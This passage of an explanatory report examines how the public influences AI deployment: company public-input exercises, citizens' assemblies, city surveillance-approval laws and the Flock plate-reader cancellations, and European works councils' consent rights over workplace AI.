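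|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | Added one principle to the rules for its next models |
| OpenAI, collective alignment (2025) | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | How its models should answer difficult requests | Revised parts of its Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour |
| Meta, Community Forum on generative AI (2023) | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should inform and treat users | Said it would use the results, with no commitment to particular proposals |

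Anthropic's exercise went furthest technically, because it trained a model on the public's principles. Participants wrote statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. Anthropic and its partner, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, turned the popular ones into a "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic uses in training, and trained a small model on it. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes. So the public can write usable rules for a model. But Anthropic kept its own constitution, and in March 2024 it announced that Claude 3 would follow a single principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

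In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test "democratic inputs to AI", but said when it announced the grants that the results wouldn't bind it for the time being. One of its founders, Wojciech Zaremba, told Tang that the company was considering how far wider deliberation could resolve decisions about AI policy, according to a Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript. OpenAI also surveyed about 1,000 Americans with the Collective Intelligence Project. Tang thought the main message was that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable and disliked it privately adjusting models for everyone. By 2025 the work had narrowed to a survey on the wording of the Model Spec. OpenAI accepted some of the changes suggested by participants' answers and postponed or declined others.

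Meta's forum was the closest to an assembly. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which also helped run the Taiwanese event, organised small-group discussions in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or behave like humans, as long as users know about it. Meta was already building chatbots with both features, so the findings gave it no reason to change its plans. Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises mostly gave their views individually, so those two were closer to elaborate polls.

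None of these participants could have stopped a release, and nobody asked them whether a company should release its product. A participant who thought Meta shouldn't build human-like chatbots could give a low score, but Meta had no procedure for acting on it. Most of the government panels were limited in the same way, though the Biometrics Council could recommend against a use.

Company exercises are still worth having because a model's rules affect hundreds of millions of people, the company can easily change them, and an individual user has no other way to influence them. These exercises are hearings, the second row in the table of powers, though OpenAI's came close to the third row in 2025 because the company published its reasons.

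### Ireland, France and German-speaking Belgium

Outside AI, some governments have tied an assembly more closely to a decision. The best-known example is Ireland, where the constitution banned abortion in almost all circumstances until 2018 and only a referendum could change it. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chosen by lot, with a judge as chair. After the assembly spent five weekends on abortion, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing it without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government drafted an amendment, which 66% of voters approved in May 2018.

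Two referendums in March 2024 are a reason not to rely on assemblies to predict what an informed public would want, although the similar percentages have persuaded many people that they can. An assembly on gender equality had recommended changing the constitution's wording on the family and on women's duties in the home. Voters rejected both amendments, by 68% and 74%. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so the assembly's version may have been closer to what the public wanted. Either way, without the referendums the changes would have been made in the public's name.

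Irish citizens' assemblies can recommend a referendum, but the government decides whether to hold one and need not act on their recommendations. Only the referendum vote is binding. The assembly clarifies the question and gives voters some confidence that people like them have examined it.

In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised a convention of 150 citizens, chosen by lot in 2019, that he would send their climate proposals "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. They made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and ministries and parliament weakened many of the others. For example, the members proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours.

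The number of proposals France adopted depends on whether measures like that flight ban count. The government said it had taken up most of the proposals in some form, while the environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% adopted unchanged. Both claims can be true, because a government that adopts 10 of 100 proposals unchanged, weakens 50 and drops 40 can claim 60% while its critics say 10%. A useful count would report the three groups separately and give more weight to the most important proposals, because otherwise an easy proposal about public information counts as much as a hard one about flights. In February 2021, the convention's members rated the government's response at 3.3 out of 10.

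Macron's promise did not bind him because he could decide what "without a filter" meant. No court could enforce the promise, and the convention had finished its work before most of the changes happened.

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of fewer than 80,000 people, has a set procedure for responding to citizens' assemblies. Since 2019, it has had a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly members, who serve for 18 months. The council chooses subjects and calls separate assemblies to study them, with new members drawn by lot. Parliament must then debate each recommendation with the assembly's members, and the responsible committee and minister must say whether they will carry it out and give reasons if they refuse. Everyone meets again later to check progress.

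A permanent body fixes two problems that recur in the AI cases. It chooses the agenda, so it could ask whether a welfare office should score claimants for fraud even if the office would prefer a question about the design of the form. It also still exists when the reply to its recommendations arrives. Parliament can still refuse everything, and it governs a small community where members and politicians may know one another, so the procedure might work less well in a large country. Paris also has a permanent assembly. Claudia Chwalisz describes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy series how its members and the city turned recommendations into legal text together. Joint drafting leaves a ministry less room to weaken a proposal after the members have finished their work.

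### The case for giving an assembly a veto

A government or company that has to reply to an assembly's advice still makes the decision itself. Some advocates have two good arguments for giving assemblies real power over AI.

Members of an assembly know more about the proposal than voters do. Participants in Taiwan changed their minds about disclosing algorithms in a single afternoon, and most voters may not spend even that long on the issue during a referendum campaign. Assemblies are also hard to lobby. A company that sells facial recognition can spend years getting to know councillors, who need donations and want to be re-elected, but it can't do this with 100 people who are unknown until the draw and go home when the work is over. Lobbyists can still try to influence the briefing, the choice of experts or the question beforehand.

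The arguments against giving citizens' assemblies a veto seem stronger. Nobody elected the members, so voters can't remove them for blocking a good system. Whoever sets an assembly's question also limits what it can refuse. For example, if the police ask only about safeguards for cameras, the assembly can't refuse the cameras themselves.

Small numbers are a more technical objection. Suppose that 55% of a city would oppose the cameras after hearing the evidence. A perfectly random panel could still contain a majority in favour by chance, and the probability depends on its size:

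| Size of the panel | Chance of a majority in favour |
|---|---|
| 11, like the People's Panel | 37% |
| 50, like the Citizens' Biometrics Council | about 20% |
| 447, like Taiwan's assembly | about 2% |

A panel of 11 would give the wrong answer more than a third of the time. This is tolerable for advice, because the members' reasons are more useful than their exact vote count, but not for a binding decision on a closely divided question. A larger panel reduces the error from chance but not the error from self-selection, which can be large when fewer than one person in a hundred replies. Requiring a larger majority would help prevent accidental approvals but would make accidental refusals more likely.

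A panel's rule for reaching agreement can also decide the result. Tang explains that in Taiwan each table of ten had to find something everyone could accept, so no table put forward the most drastic proposals. This produces moderate advice that legislators can pass. It would be a poor way to decide on a ban, because one supporter of the cameras could stop the other nine from proposing it.

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to saying which risks a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. Working out why a system failed needs specialists and speed, and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials have to respond, but an assembly could set the limits of their powers in advance. Separating these tasks is sensible, though most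 deployment decisions combine them. For example, if a welfare office's model wrongly flags 8% of honest claimants, measuring that rate is a technical task, but deciding whether it is too high depends on values. An assembly could set the acceptable rate and leave an auditor to measure the actual one. The acceptable rate would also give courts the legal limit they currently lack.

### Tang's proposal for frontier AI

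Tang sees a larger role for assemblies at the international level. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in Noema in September, Landemore and Tang call for a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to help pace the development of the most advanced models. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an October interview with Tang by noting that polls show only broadly how the public would judge particular proposals. An assembly can show this in more detail.

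Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare for fear that the others will leave. Suppose two labs each gain 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. A lab that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* can expect 4*q* from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from racing, so it should slow down if *q* is more than two-thirds. On this view, the labs need reassurance about one another more than coercion, and Landemore and Tang think reassurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators whom the labs engage, and who judge them against the labs' own risk thresholds, can't fully serve as that witness.

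An assembly drawn from many countries might be a more credible witness, since no lab or government would have chosen its members. But it couldn't inspect a training run and would rely on the same evaluators for its facts. The argument also depends on the labs preferring a shared slowdown to a lead. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing has an expected payoff of 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 4*q* however much a lab trusts its rival. Reassuring labs about their rivals then wouldn't persuade them to slow down, and only a government could enforce the slowdown.

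No such assembly has official power. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to make global deliberation central to international AI governance. It published a white paper in July 2026, then proposed practical steps for the next UN dialogue. In September it was still designing community assemblies with its subscribers. The nearest precedent is the Conference on the Future of Europe, which Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed as a model in 2023. It had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. Some of its proposals required changes to the EU treaties. The European Parliament asked governments in June 2022 to start the process of changing them, but they didn't.

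The power to force someone else to decide would probably suit an assembly better than a veto. In the city that wants live facial recognition, an assembly that opposed the cameras could require the council to answer the assembly's reasons and vote in public, with the contract on hold until then. If the council approved the cameras anyway, the assembly could send the question to a referendum. Any final refusal would then come from people with a mandate, and neither the police nor the council could avoid the question by ignoring a report. This power would have given the members of the Biometrics Council a deadline for a yes-or-no decision, which they never had.

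## Police and welfare AI: community meetings compared with council approval

Some American cities have a law requiring the elected council to vote on a surveillance technology before the police may acquire it, a yes-or-no decision of the kind the Biometrics Council never got. Elsewhere, an agency usually holds meetings and then decides for itself. Council approval gives the public more influence than meetings do, but councils with such laws have rarely refused the police a technology. Hundreds of local governments gave up their licence-plate cameras in 2025 and 2026, and most of them probably had no such law.

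### Three deployments and 22 documents

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, facial recognition in Detroit, and police surveillance technology in Oakland, California. Only Oakland had an approval law from early on. They collected 22 documents, including contracts, ethics reviews, ordinances and minutes, and each coded all of them. They recorded whether the documents quoted members of the public, where public comments appeared, what officials called the public's contribution, and how officials justified the decision. They also looked for statements by community groups that the official documents left out.

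Pandey and Saxena's study interprets documents and doesn't measure effects. They settled disagreements by discussion and didn't report how often they agreed. They chose cases that differed from one another, so the cases can illustrate how participation fails but can't show how often it does.

### Allegheny County: meetings without the families

In August 2016 Allegheny County began to score families whenever someone called its hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The stakeholders it consulted were its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document showing that the families who would be scored took part.

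People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already owned. In 2019, other researchers recorded a more basic objection from families, that the score treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. None of the official documents shows anyone considering this objection. The ethics review dealt mainly with accuracy and concluded that not using the most accurate measure would itself raise serious ethical issues.

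Service providers and caseworkers were still worth consulting. A separate analysis that Pandey and Saxena cite found that using the score alone to select cases for investigation would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children. Staff who used their own judgement alongside the score reduced the disparity to 9%. But providers and caseworkers couldn't speak for parents on whether the county should score families at all.

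### Detroit: a renewed contract and an emergency exception

Detroit's police department acquired facial recognition in 2017 under a contract that neither the public nor the council had approved. Civil rights groups opposed it at repeated council hearings, but the council extended the contract in September 2020. At that meeting, the organiser Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate defended his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every possible tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as just another preference that others could outweigh.

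In 2021 the opponents won a council ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. The police can still deploy it without approval in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology* points out that the ordinance doesn't define these and lets the police handle them in closed session. Petty warned that the police could define an emergency as they liked and extend it repeatedly.

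Police need some emergency exception, because officers looking for a kidnapped child can't wait a month for a hearing. The problem in Detroit is that the police decide for themselves when they need permission. If they declare a 30-day emergency and renew it eleven times, they can use the technology for almost a year without a public vote. San Diego's ordinance defines which emergencies qualify and requires the police to report afterwards, according to Cities Today, so a narrower exception is workable.

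### Oakland: a binding vote and an advisory commission

Oakland's ordinance requires the city to justify each surveillance technology. A Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers reviews the technology first. The council may approve it only after determining that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. Pandey and Saxena consider this a partial exception to the pattern in the other two places.

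In 2019 the commission began reviewing licence-plate readers, cameras that record every passing car's number plate, with the time and place. In February 2021 it recommended that the council ban them for two years, largely because the police had not done regular audits or presented annual reports. Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* reports that the police repeatedly failed to give the commission information it needed. The commission had no full-time staff to follow up. Brian Hofer, its chair, eventually sued the city under a provision of the ordinance that lets individuals enforce it. The police kept using the readers in the meantime.

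In 2025 the police proposed a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, which supplies plate readers. The commission voted 4–2 against it in October, as Piedmont Exedra reported. In November more than 100 people signed up to speak to a council committee, the vast majority of them opposed, and the committee split 2–2 (Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025)). A month later the full council approved the plan 7–1, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). It required the police to look for alternative suppliers during the two-year contract (Kurrant's *Oakland approves $2.25 million contract for citywide AI-powered cameras*).

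So the council can veto police plans, but the affected public can only speak at a hearing. That hearing was far better informed than Allegheny's, but it didn't stop the cameras. Opinion in the city was also divided. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, among the supporters.

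Despite the approval, the city still hadn't signed the contract in August 2026, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026). The commission was also more favourable to plate readers by then. In June, it unanimously backed the police department's annual report on them and a policy that let the police share the data with two more city departments, according to minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission agenda* (2026). Four of the five commissioners who voted had been members the previous November.

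### What official records keep and lose

Pandey and Saxena explain the three cases with what they call the legibility trap. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories, such as attendance figures or coded feedback, before anyone speaks. Comments about data security are recorded because they fit these categories, but Pandey and Saxena claim that demands not to deploy the system, which don't fit, are missing from every official record.

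The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) includes an annual police report on CrimeTracer, a search engine for police records. Police accounts ran 204,750 searches in 2024. The ordinance requires a summary of complaints, and the police wrote that they had received none, but people can hardly complain about a search they never hear of. The police also carried out no internal audit of the system that year and said they couldn't provide the race of the people they had searched for. A councillor who relied on this report would find little reason to end the programme.

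The claim is not true of every record, however. The 22 documents include the Oakland commission's minutes from 2020 and 2021, and Southerland cites the February 2021 minutes for the recommendation to prohibit plate readers. A comment file from Oakland City Council (2025) contains residents' demands to reject the Flock contract. In neighbouring Berkeley, the Peace and Justice Commission formally asked the council to cancel the city's contracts in *Social Justice Implications of contracts with the Immigration Data Broker, Flock Safety* (2026).

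Some of the evidence for the claim is also weak. Pandey and Saxena rely on a radio station's report of the Detroit meeting, which can't show what the council's own record left out. None of the documents they list for Allegheny was written by a community group, so they take the families' objection from a study outside the 22 documents. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the report on the tool's development, co-wrote that study, so the objection did reach the people who built the score.

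Officials may record a demand not to deploy an AI system, but they seldom have to respond to it. Southerland notes that Seattle's council does not have to explain why it rejects its own advisory group's advice.

Researchers could test the original claim by comparing recordings of meetings with the summaries that officials write for decision-makers. Suppose 500 speakers across many meetings ask a city not to buy cameras, and 500 ask it to delete the footage sooner. If the summaries include both requests about equally often, the claim is refuted. Pandey and Saxena would accept a different refutation, one case in which well-designed participation gave a community real control over a deployed system without outside legal authority. They found none in the research they reviewed.

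### How often councils refuse

No national count of approvals and refusals seems to exist. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws* (Fidler, 2020) found active oversight in seven of the 14 places and none in four. The other three were too new or impossible to check. By 2021, 25 places had such a law.

Southerland looked at four of them in detail. He wants to abolish police surveillance, so he has a reason to stress failures, but he draws on public records. The table combines his account with the later Flock vote.

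| City | Approved | Refused, withdrawn or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | All eight police technologies decided by September 2021 | A county-wide ban on facial recognition, and plate data only for specific criminal investigations, but kept for 90 days instead of the 45 that advisers wanted |
| Berkeley | All four technologies that the police review commission examined | A ban on facial recognition, which the council passed unanimously |
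| Oakland | The Flock contract, against the commission's advice | Bans on predictive policing and biometric surveillance, and a withdrawn $75,000 grant for cameras in Chinatown |
| San Francisco | Existing tools stayed in use during slow reviews | A ban on facial recognition |

The laws could be having an effect despite the few refusals, because police may avoid making requests they expect to be refused. One Oakland resident told the commission that the police had used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to track phones, dozens of times in 2007 but only three times since the ordinance. If that is right, having to report each use probably made officers more careful.

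Many of the approvals were also for tools the police already had. The ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024), on which American civil liberties campaigners base these ordinances, calls for legally enforceable safeguards before any deployment. Southerland found that none of the four cities had adopted the model bill's provisions for halting the use of unapproved technology, so police could keep using it during a review, which made it harder for councils to refuse approval.

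Public participation rarely made it easier for councils to refuse a technology. Seattle received comments from an average of nine people per technology, and its file on police plate readers was 353 pages long. The city concluded that it was mostly hearing from white residents of neighbourhoods where surveillance was less of a concern. Oakland's 2025 meeting was unusual in drawing a crowd.

An ordinance can also reveal violations. A citizen's records request in 2020 showed that Seattle detectives had acquired a facial recognition tool without following the rules. An investigation blamed one officer, whom the department reprimanded. Campaigners used the case to win a ban covering all of King County.

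The police may also have less political influence in cities that pass these laws. In Ann Arbor, Hartford, St. Louis and Miami Beach, proposed ordinances never reached the mayor after the police opposed them, according to a companion article to Fidler's in Lawfare. Similar laws might constrain the police even less in cities like these.

### San Francisco's ban and the vote that loosened the rules

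San Francisco's elected council, the Board of Supervisors, went further than requiring approval in 2019 by banning city departments from using facial recognition. A ban is easier to check than a set of conditions because any use is a violation. But officers got around the ban at least five times by 2024, according to the Washington Post, by asking other police agencies to run searches for them.

In March 2024 about 54% of San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which weakened the rules for other police technology. Previously the police needed the board's approval before using a new tool. Now they can use it for up to a year before submitting a policy, and can continue unless the board rejects the policy, so inaction by the board no longer stops them.

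Voters approved Proposition E, so public control does not always mean less surveillance. But a citywide majority can give up a protection that matters mostly to residents of a few heavily policed districts, and none of these ordinances gives those districts a separate vote.

An approved policy can also outlast its usefulness. In October 2026, San Francisco's police were keeping plate photos longer than nearby cities did. They said a 2023 ordinance prevented them from deleting the photos sooner (Solinsky Duryea, *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer*, 2026), although the supervisors who passed it can change it. The city's Flock contract comes up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*, 2026).

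### The cancelled camera contracts

Between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026, 284 local governments cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them expire, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a legal advocacy group that is suing two cities over the cameras. Its count excludes places that only paused or changed supplier. Most of the cancellations are recent. Michigan Public (2026) put the number at 30 or more in February 2026, and campaigners counted over 90 in August alone, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

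Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products and new city partnerships outnumber non-renewals by about ten to one (TechSpot's *Cities dropping Flock surveillance cameras* (2026)). It hasn't published the number of new customers, so outsiders can't check the ratio. If the figure of 5,000 is right, there has been roughly one cancellation for every 18 communities that use Flock.

Mountain View, California, shows why trust collapsed. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reports that the city's police found that Flock had, without telling them, switched on a setting that let federal agencies search local data. A second setting had been active on 29 of the 30 cameras, and more than 250 Californian agencies had used it for about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief turned off the cameras on 2 February 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three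 weeks later. The cameras were officially a pilot, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). A vote before the purchase couldn't have revealed these problems, which is a good reason to let councils vote again once a system is running.

Of the 30 entries that the Institute for Justice dates to October 2026, an elected council or board voted on the decision in 14, a police chief or sheriff made it in eight, and a mayor made it in two. In the other six, it is unclear who decided. The authorities ended the contract early in 21 of the 30. Since only about 25 places had an approval ordinance in 2021, most of the 284 probably had no such ordinance. A council can already refuse to fund a contract, and a police chief can cancel one, once enough residents object.

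These camera cancellations are the best evidence that public pressure can end a deployment without a veto, although not all of them resulted from public pressure. Hewitt, Texas, for example, dropped its cameras after losing state money. Cameras are also much easier to give up than a mine or a wind farm, because the contracts are short and the police can still investigate crimes in other ways. Officials who yield to pressure can later sign a new contract. When El Paso's council shut down 150 cameras, it addressed that risk by prohibiting any future deployment without its approval.

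Cities with approval laws are changing their minds too. *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026) reported in October that a majority of San Diego's council now wants to end the Flock contract. Other cities, including Dunwoody, Georgia, are keeping the cameras (Lee, 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*).

Cancelling a contract with Flock doesn't necessarily remove its surveillance cameras. In El Cerrito, California, the cameras were still on the streets after the removal deadline (Bailey, 2026, *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*). Elsewhere, police departments have unplugged or removed cameras themselves when Flock ignored their requests, according to Hughes (2026) in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service*.

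### The public-safety case for police discretion

Supporters of police discretion argue that these tools catch dangerous people and that delays lead to more victims. In a 2024 murder investigation, an Oakland detective searched CrimeTracer and found a report of a recent argument between the victim and another person. The police had stopped that person near the scene days before the killing, and later arrested them as the suspect. Tempe, Arizona, acknowledged that its cameras had helped solve crimes but gave them up over the risk of misuse (Stieber (2026), in *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*). In Oakland, where the number of officers had fallen from 711 to 636, the police and some councillors also argued for the Flock contract on the grounds that technology can make up for missing staff.

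Reviews also take time. San Diego's ordinance originally covered more than 300 items, including key cards that only city employees used. The council voted 6–2 to narrow it in January 2024 (Axios, 2024).

These are serious points, but the evidence on crime is weaker than it looks. The police choose the success stories, which can't show how often a search helps or whether detectives would have found the suspect anyway. Oakland's commission examined the cases in which the police had used plate readers and found that the technology was instrumental in solving only one. It also found that officers ran most searches within 48 hours of collecting the data, which undermines the argument for keeping it for two years.

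Mistakes by license plate readers harm the public too. Seattle's readers scanned 37,000 plates in a day. At that rate, if they wrongly flagged one car in 10,000, the police would get about 1,350 false alerts a year, each of which could lead officers to stop an innocent driver. In Los Angeles, an audit reported that the police had investigated 161 owners in two months because Flock had mistakenly flagged their cars as stolen.

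Requiring a vote doesn't deprive the police of useful tools, since councils have approved most requests. The main drawback is delay, which a city can reduce by exempting trivial items and setting deadlines. San Diego's amendments exempted key cards, but also security cameras at public facilities and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can use (Courthouse News). Police discretion is much easier to defend for a brief, specific use in an emergency than for a permanent network that records every driver.

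A welfare agency needs such discretion even less, since it can nearly always wait for a vote before it starts scoring people. But surveillance laws may not apply to it. San Diego's ordinance covers technology that monitors people or collects information about them, and Allegheny's presenters stressed that their tool used only data the county already had. A council that wants a vote on risk scores should therefore write a law that covers using existing data as well as collecting new data.

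## AI at work: advice rights and consent rights of employees

Employees in some European countries elect works councils, which can block certain technology until they agree to it. Residents of Oakland and Detroit have no such body. Employers only have to ask for the works council's advice on some decisions but need its consent for others, so the workplace is a good place to compare the two. These powers come from national law, and the EU AI Act adds only a duty to inform workers.

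### Advice and consent in the Netherlands

A Dutch employer with at least 50 staff must set up a works council. The *Works Councils Act* (2024), in English translation from the Social and Economic Council (SER), contains both advice rights and consent rights.

Under Article 25, the employer must ask for the council's advice before introducing or changing an important technology, early enough for the advice to significantly affect the decision. If the employer rejects the advice, it must give reasons and wait a month before carrying out its decision. During that month the council can appeal to a special section of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, but only on the ground that the employer could not fairly have reached the decision after weighing the interests involved. If the council wins, the court can order the employer to withdraw the decision and reverse its effects.

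Article 27 requires the council's consent to rules on monitoring staff, handling their personal data, appraising them, and appointing, promoting or dismissing people. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a local judge for permission. The judge may grant it only if the refusal is unreasonable or if important organisational, economic or social reasons require the decision. A decision made without consent or permission is void, provided the council objects in writing within a month of hearing about it.

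One AI system can fall under both articles. Suppose an insurer buys a system that drafts letters to customers and records how often each employee corrects a draft. The insurer probably has to ask for the council's advice before buying it, and needs the council's consent to use the records to appraise staff. If the council opposes the purchase and both sides have reasonable arguments, the council has to sue and will probably lose. If it rejects the appraisal rules on equally reasonable grounds, the employer has to go to court and show important reasons for overriding the refusal. If a judge accepted any cost saving as an important economic reason, the council's right of consent would be little stronger than its right to give advice.

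The employer doesn't need the council's consent on matters that a collective agreement with a union already regulates. GGI's *AI*, an article on the Dutch rules, warns that councils often get involved only once a system is in use, when an algorithm may already have judged or selected employees.

### Germany's conciliation board

German works councils have a right of co-determination over some decisions, which means the employer can't act until the council agrees or a conciliation board settles the matter. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act applies this right to technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "designed to" as "capable of", so the employer's intentions don't matter. An AI assistant that records each employee's questions would normally qualify, even if the employer promised never to read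 the records.

If the two sides can't agree, either can call the conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an impartial chair or have a labour court appoint one. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the first produces no majority. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, and either side has two weeks to challenge it in court for exceeding the board's discretion.

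This procedure discourages extreme demands. Suppose the employer wants to keep an AI assistant's logs for two years and use them in appraisals, while the council wants no logs at all. A chair who thinks that security requires 30 days of logs will side with whoever comes closer to that, so neither side can hold out for much more than the chair would grant. In the earlier table's terms, this is a veto that can be overridden by a body the employer doesn't control.

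Section 87(1) no. 6 protects employees only from surveillance. An AI system that made half a department redundant without recording anything about individual employees would fall outside it. The works council would have other rights, mainly to be consulted and to negotiate compensation for people who lost their jobs, but it couldn't use this provision to stop the system. Similarly, under the Dutch Act, an employer needs the works council's consent to monitor staff but only has to seek its advice before closing part of the business.

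A Hamburg labour court ruling of 16 January 2024 shows another limit on employees' consent rights. A medical technology manufacturer had let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts they paid for themselves (Fingerle and Schubert (2024)). It published guidelines on its intranet, and the works council asked the court to make the company withdraw the guidelines and forbid the tools. According to Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024), a law firm's analysis, the court refused because the guidelines dealt with how employees did their work, which the employer may decide alone, and not with their general conduct, over which the council has a say. The monitoring rule didn't apply either, because the company couldn't see who used the tools, when or for what.

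The ruling is narrower than it sounds because, as Loschelder warns, an employer who provides the AI can often analyse how staff use it. Loschelder gives Microsoft's Copilot as an example that does fall under the monitoring rule. Still, an employer who wants to avoid co-determination now has an incentive to let staff use their private accounts instead, which may protect company and customer data less well.

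### French courts and the "pilot phase"

A French employer has to consult its works council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), before introducing new technology. The council can't refuse the technology, but courts can suspend a deployment until the consultation is complete, and several have suspended AI deployments this way.

In January 2024 a company told its works council (CSE) that it planned to introduce AI applications. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, by the law firm CMS, describes what followed. The CSE repeatedly asked for a consultation and sued in June. The company opened one in September, but by November the CSE was back in court because the tools were already in use. The company replied that it was only testing them. On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, rejected this argument and suspended the tools until the consultation ended. All the employees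 concerned were using them at least in part, so the court treated the "pilot phase" as a first stage of deployment (Semaine sociale Lamy (2025)). The company faced a penalty of €1,000 per day per violation for 90 days and had to pay the CSE €5,000 in damages, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

Later rulings have made the boundary clearer:

- In July 2025 a court in Créteil ruled for the CSEs of two trade publishers, because generative AI was likely to affect working conditions in the press (SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*).
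- In September 2025 a Paris court suspended MedIAGen, a platform that gave staff at the broadcaster France Télévisions secure access to generative AI. About 800 people had used it since spring 2024. In the same case, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge let the company keep a new version of its HR chatbot, because the CSE had been consulted about the first version and the update mostly added topics and documents.
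- In January 2026 the Nanterre court suspended two tools for recording employees' skills at the technology company CS Group. Their functions went little further than those of the old software, which also used AI. But the company planned to extend them from two business units to everyone and use the data in annual appraisals (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026)).
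- In February 2026 a Paris court required no consultation for a four-month, voluntary trial of Copilot (CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*).

The courts mostly consider a tool's effect on employees rather than its novelty. This test is sensible, but the chatbot ruling shows a weakness. France Télévisions had replaced the technology behind the chatbot with a large language model, and the CSE worried that wrong answers could lead staff to give up their rights. The judge noted that the old version had answered only about 85% of questions correctly, so the risk was not new. A deployer could use the same reasoning to make a series of upgrades without consulting again.

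The penalties are also modest for a large company, and one in a hurry might decide to pay them rather than pause a rollout. CS Group faced two penalties of €500 a day for up to 90 days each, or at most €90,000 in total. That is about €40 for each of its 2,241 employees. However, a court can impose further penalties, and CS Group had paused its rollout before the ruling.

Consultation can delay a deployment by one month, or by two if the CSE appoints an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. The employer must give reasons for its response to the CSE's opinion and can then proceed.

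| Right | What triggers it | What an objection does | Who can let the employer go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch advice right | Important new technology | The employer must give reasons and wait a month | The employer, unless the council wins in court |
| Dutch consent right | Rules on monitoring, personal data, appraisals and similar matters | The employer can't apply the rules | A judge, on two grounds |
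| German co-determination | Technology that can monitor employees | The employer can't use it | The conciliation board |
| French consultation | New technology likely to affect employees | The employer must reply with reasons | The employer, once the consultation is complete |

### Consent clauses in American union contracts

The United States has no equivalent law on works councils, so American employees have had to win consent rights by bargaining. In 2023, Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and its film and television actors struck for 118.

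Under the writers' 2023 agreement, a studio can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose when material it gives a writer came from AI. AI output doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit. But the agreement doesn't ban studios from using AI, and it leaves open whether they may train models on writers' scripts.

The actors won a right to individual consent. A producer needs an actor's agreement to create or use a digital replica of them, and must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Exceptions include edits that leave the performance substantially as the actor recorded it. A producer can ask for consent when hiring, and an actor who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

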